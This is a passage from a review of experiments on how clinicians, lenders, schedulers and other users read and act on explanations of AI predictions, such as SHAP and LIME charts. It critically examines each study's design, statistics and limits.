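The SHAP chart also prompted ideas about treatment. One cardiologist said he would use it when deciding on medication doses and would look into problems such as anaemia. Anaemia may deserve attention in such a patient, but a SHAP bar for haemoglobin doesn't show that treating anaemia would lower the patient's risk.

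Sometimes clinicians understand the chart and still can't use it to check the prediction. Thirteen clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany commented on a SHAP display for a planned tool to detect early cachexia, a dangerous wasting of the body, in patients with lung cancer. Seven called an explanation essential. The display listed scan measurements, such as those of the pancreas, certain muscles and torso fat, and twelve of the 13 knew all or some of the terms. Yet only two felt able to judge from it whether the recommendation was valid, and ten did not.

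Both worked in nuclear medicine, where such scans are routine. Most of the oncologists and palliative doctors, who would have to explain the result to the patient, could not assess it. A clearer chart would not have helped them, because they lacked the prior knowledge that Chen and colleagues' theory requires.

### Reading strategies in CoAX

Test scores show how often people misread a chart but not what they do with the bars. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, built a computer model of the reading process. They first asked 20 university students to think aloud while guessing which of two labels an AI model would give to a case, such as a wine of high or low quality. Some saw signed bars, which count for or against a label, as in an ordinary SHAP or LIME chart. Some saw unsigned bars, which show only how much an input supports the prediction, and some saw no bars. The researchers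 identified four strategies:

| Strategy | What the reader does | When students used it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-features categorization | Settles on a few inputs that seem to matter in general and recalls cases with similar values | Without bars, or when ignoring them |
| Salient-features categorization | Looks at the inputs with the longest bars in this case and recalls cases with similar values | With unsigned bars |
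| Attribution sum | Adds up the bars for and against each label | With signed bars, or with unsigned bars whose direction the reader supplies from memory |
| Importance categorization | Recalls cases with a similar pattern of bars and ignores the values | With unsigned bars |

CoAX turns these strategies into formulas. The three categorization strategies assume that a reader compares the new case with remembered ones. The similarity of each remembered case is:

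similarity = exp(−α × d) × t^(−λ)

Here d is the distance between the two cases on the inputs the reader attends to, and t is the time since the reader saw the old case. α controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and λ controls forgetting. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so a case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and CoAX ignores cases that have faded below a threshold. The predicted chance that the reader chooses a label is that label's share of the total similarity. For the attribution sum, CoAX adds the signed bars and converts the total into a probability, so a large total in favour of a label makes that answer likely.

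The researchers then recruited 335 people online, after excluding another 165 who failed a comprehension screening. Each saw cases from one of three datasets, with explanations from LIME or SHAP. In each of two sessions, they practised on ten cases, then guessed the AI's label for 18 cases with the bars, if their group had them, and 18 without. For each set of 18 answers, the researchers fitted every candidate strategy's parameters and kept the strategy that fitted best after a penalty for complexity. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14 per cent of participants.

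Everyone else who saw signed bars matched the attribution-sum strategy. This is not very surprising, because the students had used no other strategy with such bars and CoAX included few alternatives. When the bars disappeared, only 32 to 65 per cent kept adding up remembered contributions, depending on the dataset. People with unsigned bars were more divided, and 22 to 35 per cent seemed to ignore the bars. Bin Rawshan and colleagues infer that hiding the negative contributions makes a chart harder to use well.

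They compared CoAX with three standard machine-learning models set up to imitate each participant. The table converts their measure of fit into the typical probability that a model gave to the answer the participant chose. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The table also includes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes a model for each adjustable parameter. A lower BIC is better.

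| | No bars | Unsigned bars | Signed bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical probability, CoAX | 63% | 68% | 73% |
| Typical probability, best standard model | 56% | 55% | 65% |
| BIC, CoAX | 26.0 | 25.8 | 25.7 |
| BIC, best standard model | 26.7 | 27.0 | 21.3 |

CoAX fits individual answers better than the alternatives, but far from perfectly. With signed bars, the case that matters most for SHAP and LIME, its advantage disappears after BIC's penalty for extra parameters. Two of the standard models then have lower BICs, although Bin Rawshan and colleagues mark CoAX as the best. They also seem to measure its fit on the same 18 answers used to set its parameters, which favours a flexible model. Its predictions for whole groups are much closer, with a correlation of 0.99 between simulated and human accuracy.

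The task makes signed charts look more useful than they are. SHAP's bars and the base value add up to the model's output, so a reader can work out the AI's answer by adding them, without learning anything about how it treats wine. A loan officer gains nothing from this, because the recommendation is already on his screen. People who had practised with either kind of bars generally guessed better without them than people who had never seen any, which is better evidence of learning. CoAX doesn't cover the officer's next step, deciding whether the recommendation is right.

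### Lending after seeing LIME's weights

Readers may also take a chart about a model as information about the world. *Expl(AI)ned*, a working paper by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), first described an experiment in which 607 online participants decided whether to lend money to strangers. Participants started each round with 10 units. Lending them returned 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so lending paid off on average if the chance of repayment was above one half. The borrowers were real people whose decisions the researchers had recorded in an earlier study.

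Participants saw ten of each borrower's characteristics, including gender, patience, competitiveness and whether the borrower had older siblings. The experiment had five stages:

1. They made ten lending decisions without help.
2. They chose the three characteristics they most wanted to see before another decision, which revealed what they thought mattered.
3. They made 20 decisions with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. For 301 of them, the screen also had LIME's weights as red and green bars, while the other 306 saw only the prediction.
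4. They chose three characteristics again.
5. They decided about the ten borrowers from the first stage again, without the AI.

Participants learned outcomes only at the end of the experiment, and only for the rounds that counted towards their pay, so they could not check the AI or the bars against results while deciding. The AI was correct for 70 per cent of the borrowers in the experiment.

The bars changed how people weighed the information. The LIME bars showed competitiveness as the strongest influence, counting against the borrower. Patience counted in the borrower's favour, and being male counted against him. Compared with the group that saw only predictions, people who saw the bars gave more weight in their decisions to competitiveness (by 7.9 percentage points per standard deviation), gender (4.9) and patience (3.9). They gave 4.7 points less weight to agreeableness, which the bars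 showed as fairly unimportant.

They also became 5.2 percentage points less likely, on the same standardized scale, to follow a prediction that the borrower would repay. Bauer and colleagues suggest that participants stopped following such predictions blindly and looked more closely at particular characteristics. A chart can therefore bring someone's reasoning closer to the model's while leading them to accept fewer of its recommendations.

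After seeing the bars, people adjusted their beliefs about borrowers unevenly. The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to absorb information that fits one's beliefs and discount information that doesn't. The amount people adjusted also depended on how much they trusted the AI's accuracy. In the published 2023 article, Bauer and colleagues add that misconceptions can persist and even accumulate this way, and that the changed beliefs can carry over to decisions in related areas. They report consistent results from a second experiment, in which 153 property professionals estimated the listing prices of German apartments with SHAP explanations.

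This matters for the loan officer because LIME describes what the model does near one applicant. Suppose he already suspects that young people are bad borrowers. A chart that shows youth counting against one applicant may strengthen his suspicion, while a chart that shows it counting in favour of the next may not weaken it. After a year of accurate charts, he could be more confident in his suspicion even though the model doesn't treat youth as a general mark against applicants. In the experiment, participants could sometimes learn something true from the bars, since the AI had found some real patterns, but without results to check against, they couldn't separate those patterns from the AI's mistakes.

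### Two explanations for a fined rider

More explanation can also weaken acceptance. *Demystifying AI for the Workforce*, a paper in the *Journal of Management Studies*, reports an experiment in which delivery riders responded to a scenario where an AI system fined them for a late delivery. The riders read explanations in words, not SHAP or LIME charts. The journal's summary, *When AI Becomes Your Boss*, gives the sample as 1,107 workers from a major food-delivery platform in China.

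The explanations varied in two ways. According to The Dong-A Ilbo, a Korean newspaper, a factual version told the rider that the delivery was three minutes late and that the rules required a fine. A counterfactual version added that the rider could have avoided the fine by accepting only orders he could finish on time. A local version gave details of this delivery, such as a delay of 3 minutes and 15 seconds, while a global version stated the general rule that late deliveries lead to fines.

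Counterfactual and local explanations each raised the riders' acceptance of the AI's decision. The newspaper reports that riders who got both felt resistance to the decision. *Demystifying AI for the Workforce* makes the milder claim that the combination can overwhelm workers and so reduce the positive effects, which doesn't mean that acceptance fell below where it would have been with neither explanation. A follow-up with a simpler scenario confirmed the results.

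Scimex's *AI bosses are creating a new problem for gig workers* quotes Miles Yang of Macquarie Business School on the research. He blames the effort of processing layered explanations, which is plausible for riders under time pressure. The combined message may also have felt like a reproach, because it stated exactly how late riders were and how they could have avoided it. Either way, their acceptance was an attitude to a penalty already decided, not a choice to follow advice.

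Eight of the 15 professionals in the cardiology interviews wanted several explanations combined. One suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the counterfactuals only when the user clicks for them. The riders were not given that option, and neither study tested whether it would prevent the overload.

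## Ordering blood before surgery: SHAP against a clinical explanation

Before many operations, a doctor decides how many units of red blood cells the hospital should have ready. *Multicenter Validation of a Machine Learning Model for Surgical Transfusion Risk* explains that typing, screening and matching blood can take hours or days. In the operating room, a delay of minutes can threaten the patient's life. But preparing blood for someone who probably won't need it costs money and makes waste more likely. Hospitals usually follow a schedule that bases the order only on the type of operation.

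Habit also affects how much blood clinicians order. For *Assessing Health Care Professionals’ Perceptions of a New System in Clinical Workflows* (2026), Park, Ock and colleagues held focus groups with 14 staff at a large Korean hospital. One participant said that colleagues routinely ordered three units even when they transfused none. Advice from a model could reduce such orders, but also the order for a patient who is about to bleed heavily.

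*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports an experiment on how far clinicians follow advice when it comes with different explanations. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before surgery. They were free to follow or ignore the advice, unlike the fined riders.

### Three versions of the advice

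Each clinician read a vignette (a short written case), made a decision, received the system's advice and decided again. The advice came in three versions: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Every clinician used all three, and each version came with six vignettes.

An invented patient shows how the screens might differ:

| Version | What the surgeon sees |
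|---|---|
| Result only | Recommended order: 1 unit |
| Result with SHAP | The same recommendation, with bars that start from an average of 2.0 units: keyhole operation −0.7, haemoglobin −0.4, age +0.1 |
| Result with SHAP and clinical interpretation | The same recommendation and bars, plus a note: haemoglobin is in the normal range and this operation rarely causes heavy bleeding, so one unit should be enough |

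A surgeon who first planned to order 3 units and ordered 2 after this advice would have a weight of advice of 0.5.

The researchers counterbalanced the design by varying the order of the versions between clinicians. Otherwise, clinicians might have followed the last version most because they had got used to the system. Counterbalancing spreads such effects evenly but doesn't remove them. A surgeon who reads the clinical notes first may remember them when she later sees a result on its own, which would make the versions look more alike than they are.

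Clinicians also rated each version on three questionnaires. The System Usability Scale has ten statements about how easy a system is to use. The other two, a trust scale and an explanation satisfaction scale, come from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) and have eight statements each. *Features of Explainability* (2022) adapted their wording for an app. Its trust statements include "I am wary of the app", which counts against trust, and one of its satisfaction statements is that the explanation "lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the app". Someone who agrees with that statement feels able to judge but may still be unable to.

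### How far clinicians moved

Overall weight of advice was about 0.50 with the result only, 0.61 with SHAP, and 0.73 with both SHAP and the clinical interpretation. These are averages of the subgroup results, weighted by group sizes worked out from the questionnaire scores, and rounding could shift them by about 0.01.

| Group | Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation | p-value |
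|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 11 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows | 9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
| Residents | 43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Medical departments | 24 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Surgical departments | 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |
| Emergency departments | 14 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| Other departments | 5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.368 |

On a favourable reading, SHAP led clinicians to accept more of the advice than the result alone did, and a clinical interpretation increased acceptance further. Average acceptance rose at both steps in every group, but the table's seven rows count everyone twice, once by rank and once by department, so they provide less independent support than they seem to. At the overall averages, a surgeon who first chose 3 units and was advised to order 1 would end at 2.0 units with the result only, 1.8 with SHAP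 and 1.5 with the clinical interpretation.

Each p-value in the table comes from a Friedman test, which ranks the three versions for each clinician and checks whether the ranks differ more than chance would explain. A low value means at least one version differs from another, but not which one. The result for faculty therefore doesn't establish that SHAP alone made a difference, even though their average rose from 0.34 to 0.57.

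Showing which versions differ in acceptance requires a pairwise test, which compares two versions at a time. In its abstract, *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* claims greater acceptance for the clinical explanation than for SHAP alone or the bare result. The abstract does not claim greater acceptance for SHAP alone than for the bare result. The evidence for the clinical explanation is therefore firmer than the evidence for SHAP alone.

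Residents made up about two-thirds of the sample. Their average rose by only 0.08 with SHAP and by a further 0.14 with the clinical interpretation. The large rise with SHAP among faculty is based on 11 people.

Surgical departments are the obvious users of a tool for ordering blood before surgery, but their clinicians responded least to the explanations. The p-value of 0.670 doesn't show that explanations fail with surgeons, because a test on 20 people whose answers varied widely can easily miss a moderate effect. Finding a significant result in one department but not in another doesn't show that the two differ either. The researchers would have to test that difference directly.

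### Trust without much more acceptance

The surgical departments' questionnaire scores rose much more clearly than their weight of advice:

| Surgical departments | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 25.05 | 28.95 | 30.90 | < 0.001 |
| Explanation satisfaction | 17.95 | 25.65 | 31.00 | < 0.001 |
| Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |

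If clinicians rated each statement from 1 to 5, as is usual, the trust and satisfaction scores could range from 8 to 40. With SHAP, surgical clinicians' trust scores rose by almost four points, but the clinicians moved hardly any further toward the advice. A hospital that evaluated the tool by questionnaire could easily have expected a larger change in behaviour.

Trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance across the experiment, but this doesn't show that trust caused acceptance. The clinical interpretation may have raised both separately, for example by giving clinicians useful information about the patient. Clinicians may also have reported more trust because they had just followed the advice. And the trust scale partly measures acceptance itself, with statements such as "I like using the system for decision making".

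Satisfaction scores were also almost bound to be higher for the explained versions, because clinicians who saw only a result had to rate an explanation that was hardly there. A low score from them is therefore weak evidence about the result's value to them. *Metrics for Explainable AI* treats the idea that satisfying explanations improve people's performance as a hypothesis for researchers to test, and we should treat it the same way here.

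The overall usability score rose from 60.3 with the result alone to 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with the clinical interpretation. Clinicians felt more confident using the versions with explanations, and their ratings of the system as unnecessarily complex stayed almost the same, at 1.97, 1.97 and 1.94 out of 5. At least in this setting, the extra explanation did not seem to overload them.

### Clearer language or more information

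The clinical interpretation may have helped by putting the SHAP values into plain words, but it may also have helped by giving clinicians more information. In the invented example, the note adds that the patient's haemoglobin is normal and that the operation rarely causes heavy bleeding. Neither fact appears in the SHAP bars, and a surgeon might reasonably order less blood because of them, whether or not she understood SHAP.

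Heart specialists have asked for this kind of addition. One, interviewed by Haas and colleagues, said the SHAP chart would be complete if it included normal ranges. These ranges are medical knowledge that helps a doctor interpret a patient's value, and they aren't part of the explanation of the model.

The format of an explanation could matter too, as Rago and colleagues concluded from their cancer-risk study. In *CHiRPE* (2026), a study of software that analyses clinical text, clinical experts gave the highest interpretability ratings to SHAP plots of symptoms combined with narrative summaries, and lower ones to ordinary SHAP bar plots and heatmaps of single words. Six of the experts' 20 comments favoured a graph with text. The ratings support the idea that clinicians like the combination, but not that it changes their decisions.

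The blood-ordering experiment did not test the clinical interpretation without SHAP. The rise from 0.61 to 0.73 therefore shows what the interpretation added to SHAP, but not whether the SHAP chart was still useful alongside it. If showing the result with just two sentences of clinical text had also produced 0.73, a hospital could leave out the chart.

Staff in the focus groups received materials in advance and saw a demonstration, but still had trouble with the underlying calculations. Park and colleagues report that participants' understanding "remained limited even with explainable AI functions". Many wanted to know how a personalized calculation could reduce the total amount of blood doctors order. SHAP bars for one patient can't explain this, because the question is about the tool's purpose.

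### Whether the advice deserved acceptance

The experiment's reported outcomes are acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability. None compares the clinicians' orders with the blood patients needed, and the abstract does not state whether any of the advice was wrong. Researchers can't observe overreliance without advice known to be wrong, so these results can't show whether the explanations made reliance more appropriate. Raees and Papangelis's review excluded studies that measured only things like agreement with the AI or switching to its answer.

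More acceptance might still have been an improvement. If doctors order too much blood out of habit and the model is more accurate than they are, moving their orders toward its advice will usually help. The focus groups discussed a tool for thoracic surgery. Park and colleagues cite the 2025 experiment when they describe that tool, so the two projects are closely linked. Hur, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *Development, validation, and usability evaluation of machine learning algorithms*, built the tool from the records of 7,843 operations. It predicted red-cell needs more accurately than a schedule based on the type of procedure and recommended about 200 fewer packs.

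But the tool's predictions accounted for only about 40 per cent of the variation between patients, and the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was about 3.2 packs. A surgeon with good information about a particular patient should sometimes overrule a tool like this. Focus group participants named some of that information, including earlier immune reactions to donor blood, allergic reactions and rare blood requirements. The algorithm does not use these factors, so a SHAP chart has no bar for them. A fluent clinical note could make the recommendation seem complete despite these omissions.

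The weight of advice doesn't measure outcomes, and ordering too much blood has very different consequences from ordering too little. If a surgeon cuts her order from three units to one on the model's advice and the patient needs none, the hospital prepares two fewer unnecessary units. If the patient needs five, the team may have to find four more during the operation.

Evidence from elsewhere in medicine is mixed on whether explanations improve decisions. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In some studies, explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust, which the reviewers consider desirable because it may stop clinicians from accepting the advice.

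### Ten clinicians and wrong predictions

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, did include wrong advice. They asked ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, to assess predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed hospital or home care. Five specialized in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each assessed ten real cases and saw three explanations for every case:

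- SHAP, applied to a complex model made of many decision trees.
- AraucanaXAI, which fits one small decision tree to that model's behaviour near the patient and can turn it into if-then rules.
- A Bayesian network, a separate model that represents how the inputs and the outcome depend on one another and needs no added explanation method.

Clinicians rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them make a proper decision. SHAP scored highest on both. Infectious-disease specialists preferred it in 72 per cent of cases. Emergency doctors chose SHAP in 44 per cent and AraucanaXAI in 36 per cent, and one of them said AraucanaXAI's trees resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked, and both averaged 17 seconds on SHAP and more than 30 on AraucanaXAI.

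Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were. The clinicians still agreed with 86 of the 100 predictions they assessed. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they also agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones.

Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and suggest that explanations may encourage it. The high agreement is worrying, but the study can't show that explanations caused it, because no clinician assessed the predictions without them. The researchers asked about agreement only after showing all three explanations, so they can't attribute it to SHAP or any other one of them. They also didn't record what clinicians would have decided before seeing the predictions, so some may have reached the same wrong answer unaided.

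The results should be read with caution for two further reasons. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, and the think-aloud sessions suggested that many of these cases were borderline. The researchers also showed every clinician the five correct predictions before the five wrong ones, to avoid putting them off the system early. Clinicians may therefore have learned to trust the system just before they saw its wrong predictions.

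Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record decisions before and after each explanation, as the blood-ordering experiment did. A stronger test would combine that design with the deliberate errors used in Pavia, presented in random order, and add a version with the clinical interpretation but no SHAP chart.

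## Intensive-care doctors and nurse schedulers: explanations that did not change acceptance

Nurse schedulers at one hospital accepted about three-quarters of an AI tool's suggestions, whether or not the screen gave a reason for each one (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*). In the blood-ordering experiment, by contrast, clinicians moved further toward the advice when it came with an explanation.

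Twelve of the 16 participants were ward managers or assistant managers, who regularly draw up shift plans, and the other four were registered nurses. The tool they tested uses hand-written rules to give shift plans penalty points for having too many or too few staff or for breaking working-time limits. It then looks for single changes that lower the penalty, such as giving a nurse a day off instead of an early shift. It explains each change without SHAP, in one line naming the part of the penalty that the change reduces most, such as "reduction of overstaffing". This line is accurate, but an experienced planner may already have noticed the overstaffing.

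Each participant accepted or declined six suggestions on a screen with reasons and six on a screen without them. The researchers varied which screen came first.

| Average | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in own decisions, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Score on a trust questionnaire | 5.35 | 5.32 |

None of these differences was significant (p = 0.729 for acceptance and p = 0.890 for confidence). People who felt more confident in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions, and the explanations did not reliably change that pattern.

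In interviews, the participants sounded much more enthusiastic. The researchers classified 49 remarks about explanations as 32 positive, 13 neutral and four negative. Five participants said that the explanations made them more willing to act on the advice. The interview questions may have prompted some of this enthusiasm. One participant's support for the claim that explanations improved trust was a "yes" when the moderator asked whether they did. Three participants had not noticed the explanations.

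Eye-tracking glasses showed that the reasons attracted attention. Participants spent 18.8 per cent of their viewing time on the advice area when it gave no reasons and 23.7 per cent when it did, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2 to 63.5 per cent. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that participants treated the reasons as reassurance and checked the plan less. That is possible, but the reasons also added text to read in the advice area. A planner who knows that a change is meant to reduce overstaffing also knows what to look for in the plan, so a shorter check is not necessarily worse.

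Rollwagen and colleagues acknowledge that having 16 participants limited the study's statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real effect. The published averages don't show how closely each person's totals with and without reasons were correlated. Assuming a moderate correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.8 fewer accepted suggestions to 0.9 more. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the reasons would have had to raise acceptance by about 1.2 suggestions. Participants declined only about 1.6 suggestions on average without reasons, so an effect that large would have turned most refusals into acceptances.

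### Two drug doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment in which 86 intensive-care doctors (31 senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior) prescribed for patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Experts disagree about the best doses, so the researchers had no correct answers to score against.

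Every doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer. The first four were the same for everyone and served as practice. The other 12 came from a pool of 24 patients and fell into four arms:

- The patient's data alone.
- The data and a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients.
- The data and an AI system's recommended doses.
- The data, the recommended doses and a feature-importance explanation.

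The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a system trained on the treatment records of 17,083 patients. It sorts each patient into one of 750 groups and recommends doses for that group. The explanation listed the five measurements, out of more than 40, on which the patient was closest to the group's average.

Unlike a SHAP chart, this list helps explain why the system put the patient in a particular group, but not why it recommends a particular dose. If a patient's calcium level almost exactly matched the group average, calcium could top the list even if it did not affect how much fluid she needed. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

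Doctors gave only one answer per patient, so the researchers could not calculate a weight of advice. They compared the doses of doctors who had seen the same patient in different arms:

| Average difference from doctors who saw only the data | Fluid, ml per hour | p-value | Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
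| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's recommendation changed what doctors prescribed, but the explanation had no visible further effect for either drug. The researchers ignored the direction of each difference, so a dose 50 millilitres lower counted the same as one 50 millilitres higher. Part of each figure is noise, because two groups of doctors would differ a little by chance even without advice. This may be why a difference of 70 for other doctors' doses was far from statistically significant.

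The p-values in the table compare each arm with the patient's data alone. The table gives no p-value for the comparison that matters here, between the AI's recommendation with and without the explanation. If the published standard deviations, 83 and 60 millilitres per hour, describe how the difference varied across all 24 patients, the 95 per cent interval for the explanation's added effect on fluid would run from about −47 to +37 millilitres per hour. If they describe single prescriptions instead, the interval would be much narrower.

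Prescriptions also varied more between doctors when the recommended dose was higher than usual, and less when it was lower. The same happened when doctors were shown other doctors' doses, so the effect was not specific to AI. A hospital that introduced such a tool to make prescribing more uniform might make it more varied for some patients.

Neither enthusiasm for AI nor experience predicted much about who followed the recommendations. The strongest of the four correlations, between years of experience and the distance from the recommended vasopressor dose, was only −0.086. (Nagendran and colleagues call it non-significant, though its p-value of 0.047 is just below the usual threshold.)

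The researchers suggest several reasons why the explanation had no added influence. The recommendation alone may have persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion. The explanation may have been too basic to convince anyone. Or doctors making one demanding decision after another may have settled early into a habit of using the explanations or ignoring them. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because it recorded the doses but not the reasoning behind them.

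### Where doctors looked when the advice was unsafe

The same team followed its computer-screen study with one in a simulated hospital room. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors examined a patient mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. An experimenter playing a nurse asked them for fluid and vasopressor doses. The doctors then saw a recommendation on a large screen and could change their answer.

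The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Of each doctor's six cases, four had safe doses and two had doses that were dangerously high or low. Four explanations surrounded every recommendation:

- A statement of how much better the system rated the recommended dose than the alternatives.
- The predicted change in the patient's risk of death.
- The five most important inputs.
- The three past cases that had most influenced the system.

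Doctors looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice (p = 0.002). An explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not significant.

Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the extra attention to the recommendation itself, but their figures are less clear. The averages appear to be for one explanation, in which case the four together received about 76 of the 258 extra fixations. Their power calculation also indicated that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference of this kind, so the study doesn't establish that doctors ignored the explanations when the advice was dangerous.

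The doctors also had little reason to study the explanations more closely. For each patient, the explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so they could not reveal an unsafe dose. Nagendran and colleagues did this to keep the experiment simple and acknowledge it as a limitation. A faithful explanation of dangerous advice might include an obviously wrong reason, but this experiment did not test whether doctors would notice one.

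Doctors seem to have rejected many of the unsafe vasopressor doses. Their final doses differed from the unsafe recommendations by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and from the safe ones by 0.04. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 millilitres per hour for unsafe recommendations and 171 for safe ones. Every doctor saw explanations with every recommendation, so the simulation can't show how the explanations affected acceptance.

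### Ten different responses to the same explanations

An average can stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found this among nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar who estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, but in this study they had to judge by eye, which they had not been trained to do.

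The participants assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations used prototypes, not SHAP. They highlighted part of the new image beside a similar part of a training image, following the reasoning that this fetus is about 30 weeks old because it looks like an earlier one of that age.

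| Average | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |

The model's estimates clearly helped, unsurprisingly, since its average error was only 9.4 days. Adding explanations made no significant further difference.

Individual results varied widely around these averages. When the explanations appeared, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 per cent, while another's fell from 97 to 69 per cent. Six participants became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. The participant whose agreement fell said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Another found them very confusing because the highlighted areas often seemed unrelated to the image.

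Changes in agreement this large over 65 images are unlikely to be due to chance. But the explanations always came in the last stage, so practice or a change of approach between sessions could have contributed. Nicolson and colleagues found no factor measurable beforehand, such as age, experience or attitude to AI, that predicted who would benefit.

They also proposed a way to judge reliance on numerical advice, where even a good estimate is rarely exactly right. Participants rely appropriately if they move closer to the model's estimate when it is more accurate than their own first estimate, and do not move closer when it isn't. Suppose the fetus is 30 weeks old and the model estimates 29. A sonographer who first said 26 should move toward the model, but one who first said 30 should not. Unlike the weight of advice, this measure depends on the true answer, but not on how far the person moves.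 Appropriate reliance was 65.8 per cent without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, again not a significant difference (p = 0.3).

Trust did not rise either. Average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" increased from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5 after participants saw the explanations, though this could be chance (p = 0.084).

### What clinicians report and what they do

Doctors in the prescribing experiment rated the explanations poorly, at 2.22 out of 5 among doctors in training and 1.97 among senior doctors. Doctors who rated them higher did not follow the explained recommendations more closely. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on such ratings to evaluate explanations. In the simulation, ratings were higher, averaging 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they did not correlate with how often doctors looked at each explanation.

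Both results are weaker than they first appear. A doctor can follow an explained recommendation closely because she would have followed it without the explanation, so how closely she follows it doesn't measure the explanation's influence. The researchers would have needed many more cases per doctor to measure that influence for each one. In the simulation, the past cases took more reading than the chart of important inputs, and people can look longest at what they find hardest to understand.

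Sonographers who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their errors more when given them. The correlation between helpfulness and the change in error was strong (−0.74), but the study had only ten participants and the researchers examined many possible predictors, so a larger study might well find a weaker one. The result also concerns accuracy, while the prescribing experiment compared ratings with acceptance, and an explanation can help someone by showing them which advice to reject.

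Clinicians can also like an explanation because it confirms their first guess, which gives them no reason to change their decision. Most of the heart-care professionals whom Haas and colleagues interviewed liked that the SHAP chart matched their own judgement.

A hospital that introduces SHAP explanations will probably find that people who use them are happier with the system. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 156 nurses who used a scheduling system with SHAP explanations. Of these, 82 viewed the explanations regularly, and nurses who viewed them more often were more satisfied (r = 0.456). The researchers point out that satisfied nurses may have been more inclined to look. They did not test whether the nurses understood the explanations.

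### Why the blood-ordering result was different

Three of these studies compared advice with and without an explanation, as the blood-ordering experiment did:

| | Blood ordering | Nurse scheduling | Prescribing | Fetal age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 16 | 86 | 10 |
| Explanation | SHAP chart | One-line reason | Five measurements closest to a group average | Similar training images |
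| Measure | Weight of advice | Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | Difference in fluid dose, ml per hour | Weight of advice |
| Advice alone | 0.50 | 4.44 | 90 | 0.65 |
| Advice with explanation | 0.61 | 4.50 | 85 | 0.71 |

The difference in results may come from the displays. A SHAP chart gives the surgeon the size and direction of each input's contribution to the recommended number of units. The intensive-care doctors saw a list that gave neither size nor direction, and the schedulers saw a short statement of a goal. So none of the three later columns shows that SHAP fails to increase acceptance. Nagendran and colleagues' result is also a poor guide to feature-importance explanations in general, because their list did not explain the dose.

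The tasks differed too. Clinicians often order too much blood out of habit, and a model that recommends less may make them more willing to order an amount they already suspect is reasonable. Fluid and vasopressor doses can do serious harm if they are too high or too low. The doctors in the simulation also disagreed considerably before they saw any advice, and their first choices of fluid dose differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 millilitres per hour.

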